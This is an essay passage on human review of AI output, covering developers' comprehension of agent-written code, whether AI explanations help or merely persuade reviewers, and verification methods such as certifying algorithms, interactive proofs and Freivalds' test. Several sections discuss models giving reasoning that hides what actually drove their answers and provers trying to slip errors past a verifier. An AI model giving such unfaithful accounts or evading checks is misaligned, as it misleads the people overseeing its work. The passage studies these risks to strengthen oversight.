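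Professionals take on the same debt, often knowingly. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software agents, at 12 organisations, and surveyed another 80. One interviewee said that a week's changes had grown from a few hundred lines to ten or twenty thousand, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another had a backlog of changes waiting for review. The agents made the code harder to read by adding new conditions to long functions instead of reorganising them, and by leaving old versions beside new ones. One developer knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but had to keep going. In the account by Lin and colleagues, the debt goes unnoticed while the outputs are good, but Lyu's interviewees had noticed it and kept going because they had deadlines.

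For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) asked 17 experienced developers what they look at when they oversee an agent. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in mid-2025, when the developers were giving agents fairly small tasks. Almost none watched the agent work. They did most of their checking afterwards, and how much they checked depended on what the code was for. One developer approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would ask about it in meetings. Others let the agent work freely on prototypes.

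Even then they took shortcuts. They judged the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. They treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They skimmed summaries and function names for anything odd. When the agent used a language or library they did not know, they trusted it. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. The developer had read every line, and the lines "looked legit". A record of that review would show that every line had been read, but the developer could probably have caught only the crudest errors.

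Reviewing again is tedious too, because an agent that fixes one problem may change something else. Several developers therefore felt they had to reread everything after each fix. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems right as a description of how people cope, but it doesn't make the shortcuts safe, as the grade function's six passed tests showed.

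Not understanding the code becomes a problem when something breaks. One of Lyu's interviewees said that when nobody understands the faulty code, the team asks the AI to analyse and fix the bug, then runs tests to confirm that everything else still works. Only 53.9% of survey respondents rated this effective, the lowest figure for any of the 12 practices surveyed. It keeps the software running, but the developers learn nothing from the repair and depend on the AI for the next one. Using AI to fix bugs was also the slowest pattern in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, although the experiment used GPT-4o, a weak debugger by the standards of late 2026. A better debugger makes handing over diagnosis more tempting and more often successful.

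### Practices meant to preserve understanding

Tavantzis and colleagues collected advice from 76 sources, mostly practitioners' articles. These sources describe what people recommend, and sometimes what they do, but they are not trials. The experiments above indirectly support some of the recommendations. It is unknown how well any of them works in a team over a year.

**Stating the intent first.** Before asking for the grade function, the school's developer could have written down that halves round up and that a person should decide what to do about a student with only one score. Writing this down would have required thinking about those cases, and it would have given the developer a standard independent of the AI to compare the code with.

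Among Balepur's agent users with similar scores on the initial skill test, those who turned the requirements into their own technical instructions averaged 74.3% on the comprehension questions, compared with 65.4% for those who pasted the requirements in. Oertel's results on copying are consistent with this difference. Neither study assigned people to write their own instructions, so writing them may have reflected understanding rather than caused it.

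Writing a statement of intent takes time before any code exists. The developers in Dhanorkar's study accepted this because they expected to save time on review, though they couldn't always tell how much detail an agent needed or when adding more stopped being worthwhile. The practice becomes a formality when the developer has the agent draft the statement and approves it with a glance, because the reviewer is then comparing the AI's code with the AI's own interpretation of the task. A similar problem arises when a developer writes a careful plan and then checks the plan instead of the code.

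Cognitive forcing functions are devices that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer. In the standard early test, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), some participants had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than showing people the AI's explanations did. But people rated the most effective designs lowest, and the benefit was greater for those who already enjoyed effortful thinking. The AI in this study gave single recommendations rather than writing whole programs.

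Balepur's restricted chatbot was in effect a strong forcing function for programmers, since it would not write the code for them. The outcome was similar. Students who used it understood their code better, but students in the study still preferred the agent. One agent user admitted to rarely reviewing changes, despite knowing this would be harmful in the long run. If a tool lets people switch the forcing off, most probably will, at least when they are busy.

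Writing the whole program first would use up the time that AI saves, which was about ten minutes per task in Oertel's experiment. One of Tavantzis's sources recommends a quicker method, in which the developer outlines what each function takes in and returns, and the AI fills in the rest. For a diagnosis, the equivalent would be to write down a leading candidate and the finding that would rule it out. With either method, people can end up typing a token entry just to unlock the AI's answer. If the first judgements recorded over a few weeks were all blank, vague or changed immediately, that would suggest this has happened.

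Many practitioners recommend that nobody merge code (add it to the code the whole team shares) unless they can explain it. According to one of Tavantzis's sources, the explanation should cover the normal case, the ways the code could fail, and why the author chose this approach. People can read code and feel they understand it when they don't, and trying to explain it shows them which parts they haven't understood.

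The closest experimental evidence is mixed. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the developers who generated code and then worked to understand it had the highest scores, and took only 4.5 minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But in Balepur's study, the six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged 63.5% on comprehension, the lowest of any group. Perhaps they asked because they were already struggling to understand the code. The AI also did the explaining in that study, whereas the rule about merging requires the developer to do it.

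The rule fails if the explanation can be written, because the AI will write it and the team will learn nothing about what the change's author knows. A short conversation is harder to fake, particularly if the questions are specific to the change. But it also takes a second person's time, which is a serious obstacle at the volumes Lyu's interviewees describe. At an assumed reading speed of 400 lines an hour, 10,000 lines would take 25 hours. Teams that are serious about the rule therefore have to limit how much code they generate. Several practitioners do this by keeping each change small enough to review in one sitting.

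One of Ahmad's students used a stricter version that needed no second person, rewriting AI code and making sure they understood it before using it. Some practitioners likewise have the agent suggest code and type it in themselves, though people can also type code without thinking about it.

A model can write quiz questions about a code change as soon as the change is made. One of Tavantzis's sources describes an agent set up to quiz developers and block the change until they can explain it. Balepur's experiment shows that usable questions can be produced. In checks of several kinds of question, the answers matched the student's code 94% to 100% of the time. Two students who tried such questions without seeing the code scored 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording did not give the answers away.

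That shows only that the questions can measure understanding, not that answering them improves it. A model that can write the questions can also answer them, so a developer with a second chat window open can pass without reading anything. Questions about which functions exist also reward memorising names. Self-ratings tracked test results in both Oertel's and Balepur's experiments, so it might be simpler to ask developers how well they understand the code. But participants in those experiments had no reason to exaggerate, and developers would soon inflate their ratings if a low one delayed a release.

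**Unaided walkthroughs and drills.** In a walkthrough, a developer explains to colleagues how a piece of code works. One practitioner recommends a quarterly audit of the files that change most often and contain AI-written code, to check whether two engineers can explain each one without help. Drills would also have people practise repair. Following Oertel's experiment, someone could plant a few mutations in a copy of the code for its author to find. In that experiment, the search took about two and a half minutes for each chatbot-assisted program, a quarter of the time the chatbot had saved. This is a minimum, since real systems are much larger. If Shen and Tamkin are right that people learn from errors they have to resolve themselves, drills should preserve more understanding than walkthroughs do.

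A team can easily make either one meaningless by announcing the files in advance, choosing easy ones, or letting the same expert answer every time. More often, the team will probably just stop doing it, as happens with routine practice in Gan and Gan's model. The hour a drill takes is visible in this week's schedule, but the benefit appears only when something breaks.

### Was it ever normal to understand every line?

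Large teams have never required every member to understand everything. Programmers have always used libraries they haven't read and copied code they only partly understood, and any given employee of a big company has never seen most of its code. One of Tavantzis's sources argues that AI merely amplifies a human problem. Oertel's results give this objection some support, since people found 80% of the mutations in code they had made with a chatbot and 66.9% in unseen code. A developer who has used AI with some care may know a program better than most colleagues who will have to work with it.

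This seems right as an argument against making everyone master every line. But teams managed with partial knowledge because somebody usually knew the rest. A library has maintainers, documentation and other users who run into its faults, and a colleague can explain why their code contains an odd condition. According to Tavantzis and colleagues, the difficulty begins when nobody on the team has the missing knowledge. With AI-written code, this can happen on the first day, because the person listed as its author may never have known why the condition is there. If asked later, the AI may give a plausible reason, but not necessarily the original one.

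One of Lyu's interviewees makes a stronger version of the objection by comparing AI to a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Early programmers distrusted compilers and checked their output, and almost nobody does so now. But source code specifies exactly what a program should do, and a compiler's job is to preserve that, whereas a request in ordinary English leaves many details for the AI to decide. For example, "round to the nearest whole number" doesn't specify whether 92.5 becomes 92 or 93, so the AI chooses. More capable models will make fewer bad choices, but someone still has to know what those choices were, at least where they affect a student's grade.

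The same interviewee proposes keeping the specifications and tests and having AI regenerate the code whenever it needs to change. Lyu and colleagues call this regenerative software, and 67.1% of their survey respondents rated it effective. Developers would not need to understand code they were going to throw away, but they would need to understand the specifications and tests very well. At the school, the six existing tests would still miss the rounding error if a regenerated function contained it.

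## Does an explanation from the AI help the reviewer?

A developer who doesn't understand why a function works can ask the AI system that wrote it, and a physician can do the same with a suggested diagnosis. In most experiments, explanations have mainly made people more likely to accept the output, including when it is wrong, rather than better at telling good outputs from bad ones. The exceptions suggest what an explanation has to contain to be useful.

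### Reasons that leave out the cause

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) showed that a model can give plausible reasons that don't reflect how it reached its answer. The researchers gave language models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples. In one version, they reordered the options so that the right answer to every example was (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote step-by-step reasoning in its favour. Nothing else had changed, so the researchers knew that the pattern in the examples had affected the answers, but the models' reasoning almost never mentioned it.

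Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may well have different rates.

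Users often give hints like these without meaning to. A physician who writes "I suspect Lyme disease, do you agree?" may get reasons for Lyme disease that are based more on the question than on the symptoms. The physician can test for this by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning the suspicion. Nick Chater and Simon Myers recommend this kind of questioning in an article for Warwick Business School. They point out that people also often invent reasons for what they did, and that we cope by challenging one another's reasons and checking whether they stay consistent. But they warn that a system can pass such checks and still be unreliable. If the model suggests Lyme disease both times, the physician's hint probably did not cause the answer, but the answer could still be wrong.

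### Does the explanation make the answer easier to check?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's recommendation, so for a single decision it hardly matters whether the explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer. The paper's main example is a maze. If the AI says only that there is a way through, a person has to trust it or solve the maze, but if it also draws the route, the person can check whether the route crosses a wall. How the AI found the route makes no difference. Similarly, a model that says it carried the 1 has justified its sum, even if it actually did the addition another way. By contrast, a printout of every weight in a large linear model would be a faithful account of its prediction, but nobody could use it to check whether the prediction was right.

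The maze resembles what computer science calls NP-complete problems, whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring may require searching through a vast number of possibilities, while checking one requires looking at each connection once.

Small changes to the question can make the same explanation much less useful. If a route drawn through a maze crosses a wall, the person knows that this route fails, but another may work. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one exit is little help, and Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to all three. The same is true of highlighted text. If an AI system's answer is that Einstein was born in Ulm and it highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia,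 the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence. If it classifies a film review as positive and highlights the praise in the opening lines, the reader still doesn't know whether the critic later called the film terrible.

Fok and Weld compared their thesis with 29 published results, looking for complementary performance, where a person and an AI system together do better than either does alone. These teams achieved complementary performance in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation made verification possible, but not in 21 of the other 24. The remaining three cases are ambiguous because people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence. Two of these three came from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which also found that explanations made people rely more on the AI when it was wrong.

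However, Fok and Weld decided only after the results had come out which explanations made verification possible. Newer experiments test the pattern more fairly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on two kinds of reasoning problem. The first was visual puzzles in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In a study with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) when they saw its explanation. Their confidence held steady after the answer but rose after the explanation.

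The results were quite different for logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI's answers were right 60% of the time, and each form of help went to 20 people.

| What people saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
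| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations, written by ChatGPT-5, helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. If the explanations had only been persuasive, they would have made people worse at rejecting wrong answers. They may have helped because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check an explanation, so a reader can compare each step with the text. Even so, people accepted more than half of the AI's wrong answers.

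This result partly fits Fok and Weld's thesis but also raises a problem for it. The expert explanations came from Bansal's study of the same kind of question, and Fok and Weld had judged that the explanations in that study did not let people verify the answers. If ChatGPT-5's explanations did, then we cannot predict from the type of task and explanation which explanations will help. The reasoning could also become circular if researchers count any explanation that improves decisions as verifiable. They could avoid this by first measuring how long people take to confirm or refute an answer with each explanation, and then testing on other people whether the explanations that allow faster checking lead to better decisions.

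Even a reviewer who can perfectly verify an AI's answers must still redo the wrong ones. Fok and Weld imagine an AI system that classifies only 10% of images correctly, but whose explanations always let people tell when it is right. A person who is 80% accurate alone would reach 82% with this system, and one who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%. Both still have to classify the other 90% of images themselves, so their accuracy depends mostly on their own ability.

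Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions, but faithfulness matters more over a series of them. Suppose a teacher uses one of Turpin's models to mark a quiz. If the teacher can check the reasoning for question 12, it doesn't matter for that question that a run of (A)s actually caused the answer. But a teacher who knew the cause would have reason to distrust the model on question 13.

### When explanations mainly persuade

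An explanation can raise people's average accuracy without helping them check the AI's answer. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 623 members of the public looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a harmless mole. They also saw an image classifier's prediction, which was right for 10 of each person's 12 photographs. Some people saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence, while others also saw a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. GPT-4V had no part in making the predictions it explained, so its explanations could not be faithful reports of how the classifier reached them.

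With written explanations, people's accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the classifier's prediction was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. With the prediction alone, accuracy rose by 8.6 points and fell by 14.6. Written explanations produced a larger average gain (7.7 points compared with 4.8) because the classifier was usually right. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of classifier accuracy, this would hold whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time. A company that tested only average accuracy would therefore conclude that explanations help its customers, when they had mostly made customers more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Across all the formats tested, people with AI assistance averaged 75.8% accuracy, less than the 83.3% they would have scored by copying every prediction.

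GPT-4V seldom invented symptoms. It more often applied genuine criteria to features that were ambiguous or only partly present. In one case, it wrote that the two halves of a harmless mole did not match, which is a recognised warning sign of melanoma. A dermatologist could judge from the photograph whether the asymmetry was worrying. Most members of the public could not, so the explanation could persuade them without their being able to check it.

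A second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that wrong advice did not mislead the physicians and that they did best when shown the AI's prediction without an explanation. But the task may have made them look more resistant than they are, because their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Experience seems to matter, since medical students given the same task deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

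In a trial with 111 medical students, Teng and colleagues found that misleading AI explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct explanations brought no significant improvement over having no explanation. Students who saw misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. These results suggest that harm from wrong advice could account for much of the gap that Qazi and colleagues found between their two groups of physicians. But students may respond differently from physicians, and a trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit from correct explanations.

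In work that depends on opinion, an explanation may contain nothing to verify. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. In the experiment, 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals for improving access to healthcare. Some worked alone, some saw a recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4 to pass or reject the proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

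Evaluators who saw the AI's recommendation agreed with it about 75% of the time, with or without written reasons, according to *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an account of the study by the consultancy Okoone. Evaluators working alone reached the same decision as the AI 54% of the time, so seeing the recommendation changed roughly one decision in five. But an earlier version of the study, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), found that on subjective criteria, evaluators followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with reasons. The reasons made no significant difference on objective criteria, which evaluators could check against the application.

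High agreement with the AI would be good if its judgement were better than the evaluators'. Lane and colleagues measured decisions against those of four experts and found that written reasons brought no improvement over bare recommendations. A later version of the paper, quoted in Wright (2026), *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that evaluators who saw reasons rejected more proposals that the experts would have kept. But on a subjective criterion, an "error" is only a disagreement with four other people. The study is therefore stronger evidence that written reasons change decisions than that they make them worse.

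More persuasive explanations do not seem to help either. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that written explanations somewhat increased reliance on AI predictions but left accuracy about the same, however persuasive they were.

### Showing the evidence and holding back the verdict

An AI explanation often combines several things, such as sources, reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind separated these to find out which ones help. They asked people recruited online to judge the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Careful raters had already established the right answer for each sentence.

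The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict. They used the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as a measure of confidence, which was a fairly good guide to how often the verdict was right.

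Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, individual people 75.1%, and a majority vote among the people who rated each sentence 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the majority vote for those sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone. The gain is small because the 280 sentences are only about 15% of the set. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which probably inflates the result a little.

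Next, they gave different groups different parts of the fact-checker's output and looked at how well each group did on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

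Search results with quotations were the only form of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right, but made them rely too much on the AI when it was wrong. Showing a verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning had a similar effect.

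People who saw the reasoning and verdicts had the same quotations as those who saw only the evidence. They could have checked the AI's errors just as well, but they did worse than people with no help. Fok and Weld's condition therefore seems to be necessary but not sufficient, because a person may stop reading at the verdict even when the explanation contains everything needed to verify the answer.

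In a further round, people used the search results and quotations, and their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. This raised the combined accuracy of people and AI to 91.3%. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. By the last round, individuals working without assistance had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. The quotations then no longer helped, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made people less accurate than they were on their own. An organisation that adopts this method would need to test it again as its reviewers gain experience, and professional fact-checkers might not benefit from it.

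Another option is to show the AI's verdict later. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned people either to make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's or to see the AI's prediction from the start. Among both the public and physicians, those who saw the prediction first did worse when it was wrong. Xu's paper, *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, reports that physicians deferred especially strongly when they saw the prediction first, with a written explanation. So the physicians' resistance to wrong advice depended partly on having already formed an opinion, which agrees with the earlier work on cognitive forcing.

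A hospital could combine the two approaches by having its software show the relevant evidence, ask for the physician's diagnosis, and only then reveal the AI's. None of these studies tested that sequence. It would take longer, and physicians might make token entries, as with other forcing functions.

### Three checks on a cited answer

AI answers now often include links or references, which makes them more like the evidence that helped Jain's raters. A reviewer has to check separately whether the cited source exists, whether the answer represents it accurately, and whether the conclusion follows from it.

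Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system whether a new skin-diagnosis tool should show physicians written explanations. The system says yes, and cites Xu and colleagues for the finding that written explanations improved diagnostic accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, more than any other format.

| Check | What the manager does | What the manager finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The source exists | Searches for the title | The paper is real, and so are its authors |
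| The answer reads it correctly | Reads the passage that gives the figure | The figure is right, but it comes from members of the public, which the answer left out |
| The conclusion follows | Asks whether the finding applies to this hospital | It does not, because the physicians in the same paper did best with the bare prediction |

A correct citation shows only that the source exists. That is still worth checking, given the thousand or more court filings with fabricated citations, and it is the easiest of the three checks to automate. But an AI system that never invents a source can still fail the other two. If the AI had correctly told the manager that the 7.7 points came from the public, it would have passed the check on reading but still given bad advice about physicians.

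Exact quotations help a reviewer check how the AI read a source, but they aren't enough. Software could confirm that the paper by Xu and colleagues contains the words "LLM explanations boosted diagnosis performance", but the start of the sentence limits that claim to cases where the AI was correct. Jain and colleagues guaranteed that their fact-checker's quotations came word for word from the web pages, but warned raters that the evidence might still be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". Even with these quotations, raters misjudged about 27% of the difficult sentences.

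Checking whether the conclusion follows usually takes the most knowledge of the subject. The manager has to know that patients and physicians may respond differently to the same explanation, or at least think to ask whether they do. All three checks also start from the sources that the answer cites. If the system had left out a study with contrary findings, the manager could approve every citation and never learn of the study, as with the missing legal authority that Williams describes.

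## What can a reviewer check without following the whole argument?

The hospital manager needed some knowledge of the subject to see that the AI's conclusion didn't follow from its source. For other kinds of work, a reviewer needs much less, because the answer comes with something that is easy to check and hard to fake, like the route drawn through a maze. Computer scientists studied such checks long before language models existed, and found that a few small tests can establish a lot about work the reviewer could not have produced.

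### Answers that come with a witness

A teacher has to split 30 pupils between two buses and has a list of pairs who must not travel together. An ordinary program might report only whether a split is possible, and the teacher would have to trust it. A certifying algorithm also produces a witness, which is evidence that this particular answer is right. If a split is possible, the witness is a passenger list for each bus, and the teacher can check that no forbidden pair is on the same list.

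The program can also give a short proof that no split is possible, so the teacher doesn't have to try all of the more than 500 million ways to divide the class. It can name a ring with an odd number of pupils, say Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eli, in which nobody may travel with the next person and Eli may not travel with Ana. If Ana takes the first bus, Ben must take the second, Cara the first, Dev the second and Eli the first, which puts Eli with Ana. The teacher only has to find the five pairs on the list and follow that argument, and doesn't need to know that such a ring exists whenever a split is impossible.

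McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010), in *Certifying Algorithms*, use the same problem, in the form of colouring a network with two colours, to introduce the general idea. For an input x, the program returns an output y and a witness w. A checker, which can be a person or a much simpler program, accepts y only if w proves that y is correct for x. It must also be easy for the user to see why w proves it. (How easy is a matter of judgement, and *GraphTrials* (2024), which studies pictures as witnesses, calls this part of the definition vague.)

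The approach grew out of a bug that came to light in 1993, when a researcher sent Mehlhorn and a colleague, Näher, a drawing of a network with no crossing lines. Their software had reported that such a drawing was impossible. The algorithm was sound, but the program had a mistake that took them some days to find. From about 1995 the developers rebuilt the algorithms in their library to produce witnesses, according to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019). After that, a wrong answer could go unnoticed only if the checker also failed. Checkers are usually short enough to inspect closely, and *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes a way to prove them correct.

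As with the maze, the check doesn't depend on how the program found its answer, so passenger lists from a language model are just as easy to check. But a bad witness doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because the program may have made a mistake only in producing the witness. And for some problems nobody has found a suitable witness. In 2010 McConnell and colleagues knew of none for the problem of splitting a network in two by cutting links with the smallest total weight.

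### Questioning someone who knows more

A reviewer may be able to check a claim through a dialogue when it has no short witness. Suppose a woman claims she can tell two brands of cola apart, and her brother can't taste any difference. He tosses a coin out of her sight to choose which brand to pour, then asks her which it is. She will be right every time if she can taste the difference, but otherwise she has an even chance of being right, whatever she says, and only 1 chance in 1,024 of being right ten times in a row. By repeating the test, her brother can become almost certain that there is a difference without tasting it himself.

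This is the idea behind an interactive proof. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) describes it as a dialogue in which a verifier sends challenges, a prover responds, and the verifier then accepts or rejects the claim. The dialogue is complete if the verifier usually accepts true claims, which corresponds to a low false alarm rate. It is sound if the verifier rarely accepts false claims, which corresponds to a high catch rate. But the catch rates in the planted-error experiments were averages over particular errors, while soundness has to hold for every false claim, even when the prover is trying to deceive the verifier.

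Interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. *Making IP=PSPACE Practical* (2023) notes that these problems include showing that no solution satisfies a set of logical conditions, and that a system with several parts running at once is safe. Few tools have used such proofs, partly because producing the prover's responses can take far more computation than solving the problem. The paper presents a method that limits this extra computation, and *iSMC* (2026) describes a working tool of this type for checking the behaviour of system designs. In these cases the verifier is also a program, so the checking is not subject to human fatigue or misreading.

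### A review with a person as the verifier

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put a person in the verifier's place. Their main example is a conference organiser who has received a schedule from an AI system, with the claim that it contains no conflicts. The review goes as follows:

1. The organiser fixes the claim, the schedule and the records of who is available when, and lists every requirement that the schedule must meet. Any later change to the schedule starts a new review.
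2. The organiser draws a requirement at random, for example that Lee's two sessions must not overlap, and asks the AI for the relevant details.
3. The organiser compares the details with the records. If Lee's first session ends at 10:30 and the second starts at 10:15, the check fails and the organiser rejects the schedule.
4. If the check passes, the evidence for the claim grows by a known amount. Once it reaches a threshold, the organiser accepts.
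5. The organiser has time for a limited number of rounds, T. If they run out before the evidence reaches the threshold, the organiser rejects the schedule, though this doesn't show that it contains a conflict.

The organiser can also ask for clarification, but this uses up a round and adds no evidence.

How much a passed check is worth depends on how likely a false claim was to pass it. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly, and c the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim fails if the check would expose it and the person makes no mistake, so the chance that it passes is at most

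q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

This assumes the worst case, in which every bungled check passes. The evidence M starts at 1, and each pass multiplies it by 1/q̄. If the organiser tolerates at most a probability δ of accepting a false claim, the threshold for M is 1/δ.

For example, with δ at 5% the threshold is 20. If a false claim has a 50% chance of passing each check, a reviewer who never makes mistakes doubles the evidence with every pass and reaches 32 after five. For a reviewer who carries out 90% of checks correctly, q̄ is 0.55, and five passes bring the evidence to only 19.9, so a sixth is needed.

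Zhang and colleagues prove two theorems about this procedure. The first concerns soundness. If the claim is false, then whatever the AI does,

Pr(M reaches 1/δ within T rounds) ≤ δ.

A gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. Each check of a false claim is such a bet, because a pass multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄ but has a probability of at most q̄, and a failure reduces the evidence to zero. The AI can't improve its odds by adapting its answers to what has happened so far.

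The second theorem concerns completeness. It needs one more quantity, a, the lowest chance that an honest AI supplies what the check requires. If the claim is true, and a review without mistakes would reach the threshold within K rounds, then

Pr(the reviewer accepts) ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K,

provided that K is no greater than T. The subscripts number the rounds, since a reviewer may become less reliable towards the end. Neither theorem requires the rounds to be independent. The first requires no honesty from the AI, but the second does, because an AI that withholds the details can always get its own correct work rejected.

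The chance that a claim is true depends on how often the AI is right to begin with as well as on the evidence, so evidence of 20 does not mean a 95% chance. The guarantee also covers only one review of one claim, but people usually respond to a failed check by asking the AI to fix the problem and then reviewing the new version. If ten revisions are all wrong and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the reviewer has about a 40% chance of accepting one of them.

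In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, one language model answered exam questions and another, rather than a human, reviewed the answers. On a set of difficult science questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of 47 wrong first answers and 101 of 151 right ones without a change. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. The reviewing model chose its own challenges and used no threshold, so these results do not test the theorems. They suggest that questioning an AI has uncertain value when nobody knows how likely the questions are to expose an error.

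### A test that finds one wrong number in a million

Multiplying two matrices, or grids of numbers, is a good case for this method. Each entry in the product combines a row of the first grid with a column of the second. For two 1,000-by-1,000 grids, the usual way of computing the product takes a billion multiplications. Suppose an AI system returns a grid C and claims it is the product of A and B.

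McConnell and colleagues describe a test that Freivalds published in 1977 for checking whether C is the product of A and B. The reviewer picks a random list x of zeros and ones, with one entry for each column. The reviewer then multiplies B by x, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C multiplied by x. If C is the product, the two results always match. Multiplying a grid by a list takes only a million multiplications, so the test takes three million.

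In a very small case, A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The correct product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the AI returns (4, 4) and (10, 9). There are four possible lists:

| x | A(Bx) | Cx | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (4, 10) | (4, 10) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (4, 8) | (4, 9) | Error found |
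| (1, 1) | (8, 18) | (8, 19) | Error found |

The test misses an error at most half the time for grids of any size. If an entry in C is wrong, changing the digit in x for its column from 0 to 1, with the other digits fixed, changes the difference between the two results in that entry's row by exactly the size of the error, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two digits. The reviewer has to choose x after the AI has committed to C, just as the brother had to hide his coin, because an AI that knew x in advance could put its errors in columns where x has zeros.

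If the reviewer repeats the check with a new random list each time, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing all of five checks and at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all of ten. More checks also make it more likely that a correct product will be rejected, because the AI may leave out a number or the reviewer may misread one. If a correct product passes each check with probability 0.98, it passes all five about 90% of the time and all ten about 82% of the time.

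Five rounds would still compare well with the reviewers in the planted-error experiments. If 50 of 1,000 outputs were faulty, five rounds would let through at most about 2 of them on average, while a reviewer with the junior clinicians' catch rate would let through 42. The five rounds would also reject about 90 of the 950 sound outputs.

Slips do much more damage to completeness than to soundness. If the reviewer's mistakes account for the whole 2%, the chance of accepting a wrong product in five rounds rises only from 3.1% to 3.5%. The reviewer could reduce the damage to completeness by repeating a failed check with the same x before rejecting the product. If a second slip is no more likely after a first, the reviewer would then accept a correct product in ten rounds more than 99% of the time. The chance of accepting a wrong one in five rounds would rise to about 3.8%, because a slip in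 the repeat could hide a real error.

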